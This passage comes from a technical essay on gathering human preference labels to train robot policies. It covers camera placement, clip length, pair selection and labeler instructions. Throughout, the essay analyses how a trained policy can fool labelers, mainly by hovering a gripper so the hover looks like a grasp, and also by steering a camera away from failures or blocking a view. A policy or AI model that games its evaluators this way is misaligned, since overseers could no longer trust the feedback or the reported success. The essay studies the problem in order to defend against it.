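OpenAI kept the single flat picture and added thick white lines to the scene, but did not explain their layout or why they worked. *Multiscale 3D Reference Visualization* (Glueck, Crane and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar aid from computer graphics, a reference grid combined with "position pegs", which are markers that relate each object to the grid. A viewer can then see whether an object is above or below the grid, how far it is from the grid, and how deep it is in the scene. A labeler can use lines on a table to locate a ball that rests on them. But a hand in the air merely overlaps some of the lines, so the labeler also needs something that connects the hand to the table, such as a peg or a shadow.

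A lamp directly overhead casts the hand's shadow on the spot beneath it, which gives the labeler some of the information in a view from above. If the camera looks down at an angle φ and the hand hovers 10 cm from the ball along the line of sight, the hand is 10 sin φ cm higher than the ball and 10 cos φ cm closer to the camera horizontally. Ignoring perspective and the height of the ball, the shadow appears 10 sin φ cos φ cm below the ball in the picture. This offset is 4.3 cm at 30 degrees and reaches its maximum of 5 cm at 45 degrees. It is zero if the camera is level with the table or directly overhead, so the cue works only from an oblique view.

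Experiments show that shadows strongly affect whether two surfaces seem to touch. *Perception of scene layout from optical contact, shadows, and motion* describes one in which people judged whether a computer-generated box touched the ground. Without shadows or light reflected between the surfaces, their answers were no better than chance, even though the ground had a checkerboard pattern. They did best with both cues. *On the Ambient Optic Array* adds that with neither cue, the box always seems to touch the ground. If the same is true of hands and balls, a labeler with poor depth cues will tend to see a grasp. The checkerboard result also suggests that white lines could reveal a 10 cm hover yet leave a very small gap unnoticed.

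Shadows help with larger distances too. *Distance mis-estimations can be reduced with specific shadow locations* reviews an experiment in which people aligned objects in three-dimensional space more accurately when the scene had shadows. In another experiment, people watched a ball move across the bottom of a box. The path of the ball's shadow determined how they saw the ball move, even when its changing size suggested a different path.

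Because this effect is strong, a misleading shadow can also fool people. Cavanagh, Casati and Elder (2021) found in *Scaling depth from shadow offset* that people's distance judgments depended heavily on how far the shadow lay from the object, but hardly at all on the direction of the light. Yet the same gap produces different offsets under lamps at different angles. An object 10 cm above a table casts its shadow 10 cm to the side under a lamp 45 degrees above the horizon, but only 5.8 cm under one at 60 degrees. A viewer who doesn't allow for the lamp's angle would see a smaller gap under the higher lamp. The lamp should therefore stay in the same place throughout labeling.

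Stereoscopic video gives each eye its own picture, but it may still not show whether fingers are touching a ball. Thompson, Shirley and colleagues (1998) write that neither stereo nor overlap is completely effective for such fine judgments. Distances along the line of sight are hard to judge even in real scenes. Norman, Todd and colleagues review experiments in which equal intervals of depth looked shorter the farther they were from the viewer, even outdoors with many other cues available.

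Flat views from several directions avoid part of this difficulty. *The effects of display format and visual enhancement cues on performance* tested several displays by having people pick up a virtual object and put it in a rack. In a related telerobotic experiment, people performed better with multiple flat views than with either a single perspective picture or a stereoscopic one. Once the researchers added visual depth aids, all three displays worked equally well. A designer who can't add a second camera may get much of the same benefit from good depth markings, at least for people controlling a robot.

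### What researchers have tested on robot labelers

*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how a view changes preference labels. In the study, 31 people compared 25 pairs of robot drives past a standing person, judging each pair in all three formats: virtual reality, video from above and video from the standing person's position. Between any two formats, a participant's choices agreed only 67 to 69 percent of the time. Nobody repeated a pair within one format, so part of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency.

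When their answers differed, people tended to choose shorter, straighter routes on video than in virtual reality. The policy trained on virtual-reality labels kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 m from the person, compared with 1.20 m for the policy trained on labels from the overhead video. Both policies reached their goal in about 94 percent of runs. The view changed which routes people preferred, but the experiment did not test whether they could recognize failure.

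*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested an interface that gives labelers more information about a robot arm moving cans. It links to key moments in each video, shows each one from the clearest angle, and charts unusual measurements. It also changes the order of the pairs and gives labelers feedback on their consistency. When pairs were repeated, the 21 people using this interface gave the same answer 89 percent of the time, against 79 percent for another 21 using a conventional page with two videos.

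Consistent labels can still be wrong, however, since a labeler who is fooled by every hover is perfectly consistent. All the robot's attempts in this dataset succeeded, so labelers had no false successes to catch. The groups also gave nearly identical ratings when asked whether they might have overlooked important details.

In *Visual Integration of Tactile Information in Telerobotics*, Browse and McDonald studied a task closer to the robot-hand problem. People watched a robot grip an object and predicted whether it could pick the object up. The researchers displayed touch data in different ways, from a single number for the closing force to three-dimensional plots with arrows for forces. The results suggested that the value of such a display depends on how well people can work out the grip from the picture, so a force reading is a poor substitute for a clear view.

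No published experiment appears to have measured how often people misjudge the same successful and failed grasps when they see them from different camera positions. Advice on where to place cameras for labeling robot videos is based on geometry and on perception research that used simpler scenes.

### Choosing among the views

A fixed camera is the simplest choice and keeps the labels comparable, as de Heuvel and colleagues recommend after seeing preferences shift between formats. Before labeling starts, the designer can pose a real grasp and several hovers, render them from each candidate camera position and ask a colleague to tell the grasp from the hovers. This is safer than asking people which view they like. *Best Viewpoints for External Robots or Sensors Assisting Other Robots* (2020) cites research in which people picked suboptimal viewpoints on a robot when they chose their own. In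 a preliminary study by Lyu and colleagues, all twelve participants preferred the front view, but the finished interface illustrates only one of its five kinds of key moment from the front.

If the designer changes the view during training, the old comparisons remain in the data. A reward model fitted to all the comparisons would keep learning from labels that approved the hover, even after the new view let labelers detect it. The designer should relabel or remove comparisons that the old view made unreliable.

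One fixed camera position may also be inadequate for a long task. *EgoAVFlow* (2026), which describes robots that adjust their own camera as they work, reports that no single fixed viewpoint kept everything visible throughout a task. A moving camera can follow the contact between hand and object and also reveal depth. But if the policy being trained controls the camera, it can win approval by pointing the camera away from a failure, so a separate program should steer it.

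A close-up from the robot's wrist shows the space between the fingers, but a gap ahead of the hand is hard to see because it lies along the camera's line of sight. *ROVER* (2025) tested several methods that estimate a robot's progress using vision-language models (VLMs), which can judge images and video. All of them did best with the wrist view and worse with fixed cameras to the left and right, probably because the object or gripper was sometimes out of those cameras' view. For people, a close-up works best beside a wider view, since the close-up alone may not show where the object is.

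Several views are most useful when one judge sees them together. *RMTL* (2026) has a VLM score six views separately and averages the results, because the gripper may hide the object in any one of them. *MVR* (2026) also uses video from multiple viewpoints to deal with hidden objects. An average can still reward a gripper that hovers near the object without grasping it. Suppose five views each convince the judge with probability 0.8, and the sixth never does because it clearly shows the gap. The average is 0.67, higher than the 0.6 earned by real attempts in the earlier grasping example. Giving each view to a different labeler and pooling the answers has much the same weakness. A labeler who sees all six views at once can reject the clip because of the sixth.

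The table compares the options. Lyu and colleagues measured the extra time their interface as a whole takes, but the other times are estimates based on the clip length and answer times in the 2017 experiments.

| Choice | Added labeling time | False success that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed camera with lines and a shadow | Little or none | A gap too small to notice, or contact hidden behind the hand |
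| Moving camera | Little, unless labelers need replays to follow the motion | A failure while the camera points elsewhere |
| Second view at a wide angle | At least 1.5 seconds per pair if the views play in turn, or 17.5 minutes over 700 pairs | A hand cupped over the object without gripping it |
| Added close-up | Similar to a second view | A firm grip on an object in the wrong place |
| Force or contact display | Up to 39 percent in Lyu and colleagues' study, which added other aids too | Pressing hard on an object without lifting it |
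| View withheld for audits | None during training; about 5 seconds per audited clip | A failure hidden from the audit camera too, or one in an unaudited clip |

The 39 percent increase is from about 12 to 16 seconds per pair. The extra time is manageable for a few hundred comparisons, but it may be better to use the extra displays only for tasks where contact matters. Labelers also need instructions for clips where the object is hidden.

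### Keeping one view out of training

If labelers see every available camera view, training can still favor failures that all those views hide. Withholding one view from labelers lets the designer use it to find some of these failures. Suppose labelers watch a front camera and approve 50 clips as grasps. A reviewer then watches the same moments from the side and finds that the gripper was only hovering in 15 of them, so 30 percent of the approved clips were false successes. At five seconds per clip, the review takes a little over four minutes.

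The audit camera should film from a very different angle than the training camera, preferably close to 90 degrees away. Labels from its footage should stay out of the reward model's training data. Once the designer trains on them, the policy can adapt to that view too, and the next audit needs a new angle.

In a simulator, the designer can save the positions of the robot and objects and later render any moment from another angle. De Heuvel and colleagues stored enough of each scene to replay it in virtual reality. With a physical robot, the extra camera has to record throughout training, because nobody can recover a missing angle afterward.

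### What no camera shows

Christiano and colleagues dropped the torque penalties, which labelers could not see, so their robots' scores don't measure how hard the motors worked. On a physical robot, large torques use power and wear out joints even if the reward doesn't penalize them.

Training can favor a behavior that does hidden damage if it also has a visible benefit. Suppose a gentle grip drops one object in ten, while a crushing grip never drops anything but damages the contents of three in ten. If labelers can see the drops but can't see the damage from any camera angle, the crushing grip appears to have a return of 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the gentle grip. Its true return is only 0.7 if damaged objects count as failures.

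Participants in Lyu and colleagues' preliminary interviews said they would consider contact force and power use if they had the information. But a display has to show the right quantity. The researchers estimated power from how far the joints rotated, which misses the effort of holding a heavy object still. Their interface also charts only the most unusual measurement for each video, so a labeler might never see that the force was high.

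Measuring such problems directly and including them in the reward is often more reliable. De Heuvel and colleagues gave the learned preference reward a weight of 0.2 and an ordinary programmed reward a weight of 0.8. The programmed part included penalties for collisions and jerky motion, and a designer could add torque or contact force in the same way. It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize a given amount of force relative to labelers' approval, and doing so brings back some of the hand-tuning that preference learning was supposed to avoid. A fixed safety limit on force is easier to set. Checking for damage inside objects may require opening a sample of them.

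## Choosing how long the clips are and which ones to compare

Labelers can't see what happens after a clip ends, whatever the camera angle, so the designer has to choose the clip length as well as the view. The designer then has to decide which recorded clips to compare.

### Why the 2017 clips lasted a second and a half

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for the simulated robots (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the robot) and 1.7-second clips for the Atari games (25 steps). They based these lengths on how long labelers took to answer. Labelers needed a while to understand the situation even in very short clips, so shortening the clips further saved little time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with clip length, and the researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true.

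Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare entire runs. Christiano's team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

In a test on the robot tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips, and matching the clips' results would have taken significantly more single-frame comparisons. A program computed the labels from the true reward, so the gap arose because a single frame contains less behavior to compare, not because people misread still pictures. The gap would probably be larger with human labelers, because a still picture doesn't show which way anything is moving.

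The agent failed at Qbert when trained on human labels, which suggests that even 1.7-second clips can be too short for people to judge. The researchers tentatively blamed the failure on confusing clips. With labels computed from the game's score on clips of the same length, the agent learned slowly but eventually scored close to one trained on the true reward, so the clips contained enough information for learning from computed labels. The evidence is thin, since the human result comes from one run and the contractors may also have been inconsistent with one another.

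### What the labeler has to fill in

A clip cut from the middle of an episode doesn't show how the situation arose. If a ball is resting between the fingers, the hand may have picked it up cleanly or knocked it into a corner and trapped it. The two clips in a pair also usually start from different situations, because the method doesn't reset the robot to a chosen position. A clumsy movement that starts next to the ball can look better than a skillful one that starts across the table. In the Atari games, some clips began after the agent had died, so the labeler never saw the mistake.

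Labelers can't see what happens after a clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. A labeler who added up only the rewards within each clip, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, would choose the first. Knox and colleagues expect most people to choose the second.

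Researchers tested how people judge clips in a simple grid game. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a map, earning money for reaching a destination and losing money for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of clips that were three moves long. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 of the original 143 participants. They fitted a model with separate weights for the reward earned during the clip, the best total the van could still earn from its starting square, and the best total it could still earn from its final square. With the weight on reward during the clip set to 1, the final square's weight was 0.94 and the starting square's was −0.53.

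These people cared almost as much about where a clip was heading as about what happened in it. They also knew the map and the value of every square, so they could forecast reasonably well. A labeler watching fingers close around a ball has much less information and may give credit for a lift that would have failed. Because the reward model is fitted as though labelers judged only the visible steps, it then assigns the credit for the imagined lift to the closing of the fingers.

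### How to spend five hours of labeling

Suppose a designer can pay for five hours of labeling, or 18,000 seconds. At 4 seconds per answer, in the middle of the range for the 2017 contractors, labelers can compare 4,500 pairs of 1.5-second clips. If judging time grows in proportion to clip length, clips of about 3.75 seconds would take 10 seconds per answer, and the same budget would cover 1,800 comparisons. Clips of that length are long enough to show the fingers closing and the arm lifting.

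Whether the longer clips are worth losing 2,700 comparisons depends on how well labelers can judge the short ones. Suppose the robot has to learn to tell a firm grip from a weak one that slips, and labelers who see the lift choose the firm grip 90 percent of the time. A rough measure of the evidence is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. The square root is the typical size of that difference if labelers guessed at random.

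| Clips | Comparisons | Right answers | Right minus wrong | Divided by the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the lift | 1,800 | 90% | 1,440 | 34 |
| End before the lift | 4,500 | 85% | 3,150 | 47 |
| End before the lift | 4,500 | 75% | 2,250 | 34 |
| End before the lift | 4,500 | 55% | 450 | 7 |
| End before the lift | 4,500 | 45% | −450 | −7 |

Short clips are the better choice as long as labelers correctly judge more than about 75 percent of the comparisons between a weak grip and a stronger one. If the two grips look the same as the fingers close, the answers will be close to random, and the reward model will learn very little from 4,500 of them. If the weak grip looks better, perhaps because the fingers close faster, labelers will be right less than half the time, and more comparisons will reinforce the reward model's preference for the weak grip.

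A task may need both short and long clips. A clip of a second and a half can fully show reaching for the ball but not holding it. The designer could spend three hours on 2,700 short comparisons and two hours on 720 long ones. Both clips in a pair should be the same length, because the reward model compares their summed rewards and a longer clip has more steps to add up.

Another way to save time is to keep the clips short but start some of them later. A 1.5-second clip that begins during the lift shows whether the ball is hanging from the gripper. This works only if the robot lifts its arm. If labelers approve clips because the fingers are closed, the policy can learn to stay in that position, and then no clip of any length shows whether the robot is holding the ball. To prevent this, the designer can have a separate program raise the arm at the end of every attempt.

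### What theory and simulation add

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, give a mathematical account of the same tradeoff. Their algorithm trains a policy directly on clip comparisons, without a reward model. They assume that a labeler adds up the rewards in a clip and then adds a guess about how well things will go after it ends, much as Knox and colleagues' participants seemed to do. The guess can be wrong by at most ν. If each clip has *L* steps and labelers watch *N* steps of video per round of training, then with probability 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

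$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first term grows with clip length because the same amount of video yields fewer clips, which makes their average less reliable. The second term comes from misjudged endings, and it shrinks with clip length because what happens after a longer clip is further in the future and so counts for less.

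For example, let γ be 0.95 and δ be 0.05. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the largest possible return is 20. Suppose labelers can misjudge an ending by up to 5. The bound then takes these values:

| Steps per clip | Error bound with 10,000 steps of video | Error bound with 100,000 steps of video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 45 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 75 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
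| 150 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

With the smaller amount of video, the best of these lengths is 45 steps. With the larger amount it is 75, because the designer can use longer clips and still have enough of them. Assmus and colleagues also found that the best clip length rose with the amount of video in a simulation of the Half-Cheetah robot. They tried clips of 5 to 40 steps with six amounts of video, the largest 32 times the smallest, and repeated the training 4,000 times.

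Assmus and colleagues did not simulate labelers who are fooled by endings. They used the rewards the robot collected in the rest of the recording as the guess about what would happen after each clip. They also used far more answers than people could provide. At their standard budget, with 20-step clips and 1,000-step runs, each round of training had 2,250 pairs with 50 simulated answers each, or more than 11 million answers over 100 rounds. They acknowledge that the algorithm suits only settings where feedback is easy to get.

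The formula also assumes that the harm from a misjudged ending decreases gradually as clips get longer, but in a grasping task, the labeler's uncertainty drops suddenly when the arm lifts. If clips grow from 1.5 to 2 seconds but still end before the lift, the designer loses about a quarter of the comparisons and learns nothing more about the grip. A better approach is to find when the outcome becomes visible and make some clips long enough to include it.

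Knox and colleagues tested clip length more directly, on 30 grid maps with clips of 1 to 20 moves and datasets of 3 to 3,000 preferences. A program generated all the preferences from a known reward function. When the program preferred clips with a higher sum of rewards, longer clips led to near-optimal policies more often. The rank correlation between clip length and success averaged 0.80 with error-free preferences and 0.51 with noisy ones. When the program instead judged clips by how far each move fell short of the best available move, clip length had little or no effect.

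These results favor long clips partly because the researchers used the same number of pairs at every length, so a dataset of 20-move clips contained 20 times as many moves as a dataset of single moves. A designer who pays labelers by the hour would get fewer comparisons for the same money if the clips were longer. The simulated labeler never got confused about what was happening, but confusion was the main drawback of very short clips for the people in the 2017 experiments.

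### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Most recorded clips never reach a labeler, so the rule for choosing pairs determines what the reward model can learn. In the 2017 experiments, the software drew ten candidate pairs for every pair it showed. Each of the three reward models predicted which clip the labeler would prefer, and the software kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This was meant to focus labelers' time on comparisons where the models' predictions were still uncertain.

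Suppose the three models estimate the difference between two clips' summed rewards as −1, 0 and 1. Their predicted chances that the labeler prefers the first clip are then 27, 50 and 73 percent. For another pair, the models estimate differences of 3, 4 and 5, which are just as spread out, but the predicted chances are 95, 98 and 99 percent. The variance of the predicted chances is about 120 times as large for the first pair, so the software shows that pair to the labeler.

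This favors pairs of nearly equal quality. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) derive the effect in general in *S-EPOA*, using an approximation and assuming that each model's errors on the two clips are independent. They also tested whether people find such pairs hard to judge. Labelers watched videos of simulated robots and chose the one that better followed an instruction, such as running as fast as possible. The closer the two clips were in true return, the less often the labelers' choices matched the true order.

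Mu and colleagues also estimated how often a labeler could tell the two clips in a selected pair apart. They used a scripted labeler that answered at random whenever the returns of the two full runs differed by less than 30 percent of the recent average. The table shows the share of pairs on which it could give a meaningful answer.

| Task | Selection by disagreement | Selection that also favors different skills |
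|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | 33% | 48% |
| Walker running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot running | 25% | 29% |

The method in the last column first trains the robot to produce a variety of movements, or skills, without any reward. It then favors pairs whose skills have different predicted returns, while still counting disagreement. In a small test where people gave 20 labels in each of three runs, their answers matched the true order more often for pairs chosen this way. Part of the improvement in the table follows from the test setup, because the method favors pairs with large differences in predicted return and the scripted labeler needs large differences in true return.

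The human experiment grouped pairs by true return and did not measure how similar the two clips in a pair looked. It therefore doesn't cover a robot hand that hovers in front of a ball, which looks like a grasp but has a very different true return. The new selection method could even make this problem harder to find. If the reward models already overrate hovering, a hover and a real grasp both have high predicted returns, so the method is more likely to pair the hover with an obvious failure than with a real grasp, and the hover will win.

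### Clips from different stages of a task

Many robot tasks have stages. To open a window, a robot arm first has to grip the handle and then pull it. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, argues that people struggle to compare clips from different stages because approaching an object well and handling it well are different skills. It supports this with a psychological theory that people mentally divide activities into separate events, but its experiments with people did not measure whether such comparisons are harder.

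In one experiment, labelers compared 20-step clips of an expert policy opening a window and chose the clip that did more to achieve the goal. They clearly preferred clips that started later in the task. This suggests that people can answer such questions quite consistently, but that their answers mostly reflect which stage of the task each clip came from. A preference for clips of pulling the handle over clips of reaching for it does little to teach a robot the best way to reach.

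The researchers' theoretical analysis supports the same point by counting comparisons. To act well, a robot has to rank the possible actions within each stage, but it never has to choose between actions from different stages, such as gripping and pulling. Comparisons across stages help build a larger ranking that it doesn't need. In the worst case, the number of extra comparisons grows with the number of stages, or with the square of that number if labelers always prefer one stage to another. The proofs treat a task as a simple chain of stages.

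Luan and colleagues' method estimates how far apart two clips are in the task by learning how easily the current policy gets from one situation to the other. It favors pairs of clips that are close together and for which the reward models' predictions differ. The table compares its success rates at opening a door with those of PEBBLE, an earlier method that selects pairs by how much the predictions differ.

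| Comparisons | Pairs matched by stage | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

Here too, a program supplied the answers by comparing true rewards, so the improvement cannot come from making the task easier for people. In a separate experiment, labelers judged whether both clips in a pair showed the same stage, and they said yes more often for pairs selected by Luan and colleagues' method than for pairs selected by PEBBLE. This supports the method's measure of stages, but it doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes on matched pairs.

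Matching clips by stage also helps when a policy has learned to hover. A hand in front of the ball looks further along than a hand still crossing the table, so a labeler who prefers later stages will choose the hover. Each such choice raises the hover's score without the labeler having to check whether the hand is holding anything. If the software instead pairs the hover with other hands that have reached the ball, the labeler has to look for the grip. Good pairs come from the same stage but show different behavior. Matching helps little, though, once the policy has stopped producing real grasps to compare with the hover.

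### Why a shared mistake drops out of view

Choosing pairs by disagreement can hide a false success from labelers after they have approved it a few times. The three reward models learn from overlapping samples of the same answers, so they all learn to give the hover a high score. If a pair shows a hover and a waving arm, all three models confidently predict that labelers will prefer the hover, so the software skips the pair. It also skips pairs of nearly identical hovers, because each model gives both clips almost the same score and predicts a tie.

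As the policy settles on hovering, more and more of the recorded clips show the hover, but labelers may see few of them because the software selects clips on which the models still disagree. A trick can even escape human judgment completely. Three networks of the same design may all give a high score to a behavior that no one has labeled, and the software then won't flag it for comparison because it checks only for disagreement, which doesn't reveal mistakes the models share.

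Methods that combine disagreement with another criterion reduce this problem without removing it. Luan and colleagues add a constant to a score for stage matching and to a score for disagreement, then multiply the two. With one of their settings, a perfectly matched pair scores 0.5 if the models agree on it and 1.5 if their disagreement is at its maximum. If enough pairs score 1.5, labelers won't see the pairs on which the models agree.

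### Random and targeted samples

Random selection gives every recorded clip a chance of reaching a labeler, whatever the reward models predict. It also shows labelers more of a behavior as the policy uses it more often. If hovering appears in 1 percent of clips, about 14 of 700 random pairs will include it, compared with about 250 if it appears in 20 percent.

Choosing clips at random may reduce ordinary performance very little. When Christiano and colleagues compared it with selection by disagreement, using computed labels, disagreement gave worse results on some tasks. They call their disagreement measure a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much the model was likely to learn from each answer. But Mu and colleagues and Luan and colleagues both used disagreement for the older methods in their comparisons because it performed best. The better choice seems to depend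 on the task and the learning algorithm. None of these experiments measured how many false successes labelers saw under each selection rule.

Sampling the clips with the highest predicted reward can reveal a trick sooner, because the policy is trained to maximize that prediction. The designer can pair these clips with confirmed successes from the same stage, such as grasps after which the simulator recorded the ball rising with the hand. A labeler then compares a suspected hover with a real grasp, a kind of pair that selection by disagreement may leave out.

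This approach misses a trick that is just beginning to earn a high score, and it teaches the reward model little about ordinary behavior. A designer with 700 comparisons might therefore choose 500 by disagreement, 100 at random and 100 from the highest-scoring clips, and repeat the selection as the policy changes. If hovering made up 1 percent of all clips but most of the highest-scoring ones, it would appear about twice in the random comparisons and dozens of times in those drawn from the highest-scoring clips. This 500/100/100 split is only a starting point, because no one has tested which mixture works best against false successes.

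The designer knows which clip in each targeted pair contains the real grasp, so these pairs also test whether labelers can recognize the failure. If labelers choose the hover about as often as the grasp, the designer should stop collecting comparisons until a better view or a longer clip lets labelers tell the two apart.

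## Writing the labelers' instructions and answer options

A labeler who can't tell whether a robot is grasping an object or only hovering near it still has to give an answer, and the instructions largely determine which one. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues published the two instruction sheets they gave their contractors, one for the simulated robots and one for the Atari games. In both, they asked the labeler to choose the clip "in which better things happen".

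### What the 2017 rules prevent and what they let through

Both sheets tell labelers to judge only what they see happen in the clip. This discourages them from giving credit for events they only imagine, such as a lift that never comes, and it fits the Bradley-Terry model, which counts only the rewards inside each clip. But a labeler who follows the rule strictly can't penalize a car that is about to hit a wall if the clip ends before the crash.

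The rule does not keep the hovering hand from fooling labelers. It excludes events before and after the clip, but the hover misleads labelers about what happens during the clip. A labeler who mistakes the hover for a grasp can follow the rule and still approve a failure.

Under the Atari sheet, labelers should also ignore how the agent got into its situation. An agent gets no credit for having more lives or being on a later level, and labelers should treat a clip that begins with the agent already dead as average play. This keeps earlier luck and mistakes out of the comparison. The robot sheet omits this rule, which in a grasping task would give full credit to a hand that had trapped the ball in a corner before the clip started.

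Atari labelers also had to play the game for five minutes first, because short clips make little sense to someone who has never seen the game. The robot labelers had no equivalent exercise. For a grasping task, one could be to steer the gripper while watching it both from the side and through the training camera, which would show labelers how much a near miss can look like a success. Practice doesn't clear up every confusion, though, since the Qbert agent still failed with labels from people who had been told to play first.

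For most of the robots, the sheet defines good behavior by position or speed, and for some it ranks two criteria:

| Robot | First criterion | Further guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker | The center of the body moves right | If roughly tied, prefer the higher center |
| Cheetah | Moves right as fast as possible | None |
| Ant | Stands upright, or failing that has its center as high as possible | If both or neither are upright, prefer the one moving right faster |
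| Reacher | Keeps the green dot close to the red dot | A steady middling distance beats being near and then far |

Ranking the criteria keeps labelers from each inventing their own tradeoff between speed and posture, but it doesn't cover criteria that the instructions omit. The Cheetah instructions list only speed, so a Cheetah that slid quickly along on its back would satisfy them.

### How the wording changes the reward

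On the Ant task, human labels produced significantly better results than labels computed from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the labelers' instruction to prefer an upright robot. The true reward contained a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for learning than the labelers' preference. The explanation is plausible, but it is tentative because the human result comes from one training run and the researchers did not repeat it with different wording.

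The Atari sheet lists the driving game Enduro twice, once with the instruction to pass as many cars as possible and once with the instruction to stay level with them. The same kind of clip therefore yields opposite rewards depending on the instruction. Labelers can also reward behavior that the instructions don't mention. In the ordinary version of Enduro, they tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, which helped the agent learn to pass cars, a skill it rarely discovered through random exploration.

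Rewarding progress is riskier in a grasping task, because telling labelers to prefer the hand closer to a grasp would also lead them to prefer a hovering hand to one waving in empty space.

### A rule for outcomes that labelers can't see

The pendulum should point up, but it sometimes leaves the screen. The sheet told contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers in those cases, but to prefer a visible pendulum that hasn't fallen over one they can't see. Under this rule, a policy can't beat a visible success by moving the pendulum off screen.

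The Atari sheet has a similar rule for deaths. If a clip might contain a frame of the agent dying, the labeler should count it as definitely bad.

A designer can apply the pendulum rule to grasping by having labelers prefer a visible grasp to any clip in which the hand hides the ball. But the rule doesn't cover pairs in which one clip hides the outcome and the other shows a failure. If labelers answer "can't tell" to those pairs, they never establish whether hiding the ball is better than missing it. Early in training, when the policy produces few real grasps, most clips that hide the ball will be compared with visible failures. The instructions should therefore rank a hidden outcome equal to a visible failure.

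### What "tie" and "can't tell" do to the reward model

The 2017 sheets offered "tie" for clips that look about equally good and "can't tell" for clips that the labeler doesn't understand or finds hard to evaluate. These answers have very different effects. Let *d* be the summed reward of the first clip minus that of the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model without the allowance for random answers, the slope of the loss on that pair is

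$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial d} = \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - \mu(1)$$

and training moves *d* in the opposite direction to the slope. Suppose the reward model scores a hover 2 points above a visible miss, so it predicts that labelers will choose the hover 88 percent of the time. If the labeler chooses the miss, the slope is 0.88 and the gap shrinks. A tie gives a slope of 0.38, which also shrinks the gap and would eventually close it. "Can't tell" leaves the pair out of the data, so the slope is zero and the hover keeps its 2-point lead.

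A doubtful labeler who answers "can't tell" therefore provides no evidence against the trick. Discarding these answers also gives more influence to labelers who are confidently wrong. Suppose 100 labelers compare a hover with a visible miss. Thirty-five choose the hover, 5 choose the miss and 60 can't tell. If the 60 answers are discarded, the hover gets 88 percent of the remaining votes. If they count as ties, its share drops to 65 percent, and the lead the reward model infers for it falls from 1.9 points to 0.6. The Atari sheet also asked labelers to use "can't tell" as little as possible. If that led the 60 to guess in the same proportions as the others, the hover's share would again be 88 percent.

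Ties are useful if they aren't too common. Christiano and colleagues found that ties gave the reward model significant information in games where neither clip earned any points. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested ties and skipped pairs with simulated labelers. One labeler declared a tie when two clips had similar true rewards, and another skipped pairs in which neither clip earned enough reward. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, both led to better results than always naming the clip with the higher reward. Simulated labelers that sometimes gave wrong answers often hurt performance.

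These simulated labelers calculated their answers from the true reward, so they always withheld a preference in the right cases. A person fooled by a hover sees no reason to withhold one. The experiment supports letting people express doubt, but it doesn't show that they will feel doubt when they should.

Later work handles doubtful answers in several ways. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still discards skipped pairs in its simulations. *SENIOR* (2025) records an "incomparable" pair as half a vote for each clip, the same as a tie. When one clip shows a hover, this lowers the hover's learned reward if the other clip shows a visible miss, but raises it if the other clip shows a real grasp. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, encodes comparisons as left, right or equal, with no separate code for confusion.

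*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the answer "too similar to compare" and uses it to choose later pairs from a fixed collection of recordings. The method learns a map that places clips close together when labelers couldn't tell them apart, then favors pairs that are farther apart. In a simulated drawer-opening task where the scripted labeler skipped many pairs, its success rate was 84 percent, compared with 73 percent for the next-best method. But if labelers can't tell hovers from grasps, the map will place the two close together, and the method will tend to avoid the pairs a designer most needs to investigate.

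### Three ways to handle a hidden outcome

A designer can discard unclear clips, count them as failures or send them for a second view. The choice affects real grasps as well as hovers, because either can hide the ball.

| Treatment | Effect on a hover that labelers find unclear | Effect on a real grasp that hides the ball | Added labeling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the pair | Its score depends on how the reward model generalizes from other clips | The same | None |
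| Count the hidden clip as a failure | Its score falls to that of a visible miss | Its score falls as well | None |
| Send the pair for a second view | Its score falls if the new view shows the gap | It keeps its credit if the new view shows the grip | About 10 minutes if 105 of 700 pairs are unclear |

The time in the last row assumes 4 seconds for a new answer and 1.5 seconds for the extra video. A second view is the best treatment if the designer can get one, but it shouldn't come from the camera reserved for audits. Counting the clip as a failure is a reasonable fallback when a false success would do more harm than a missed success. Discarding the clip is safest when the problem is unrelated to the robot's behavior, such as a corrupted video.

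All three treatments begin with the labeler noticing that something is hidden. "Can't tell" is too broad an answer for this because it also covers confusion about the task. A separate "hidden" button would let the software handle hidden views and confusion differently, and a rise in its use would be a sign to the designer that the policy had started to block the camera.

### How much instructions can change people's answers

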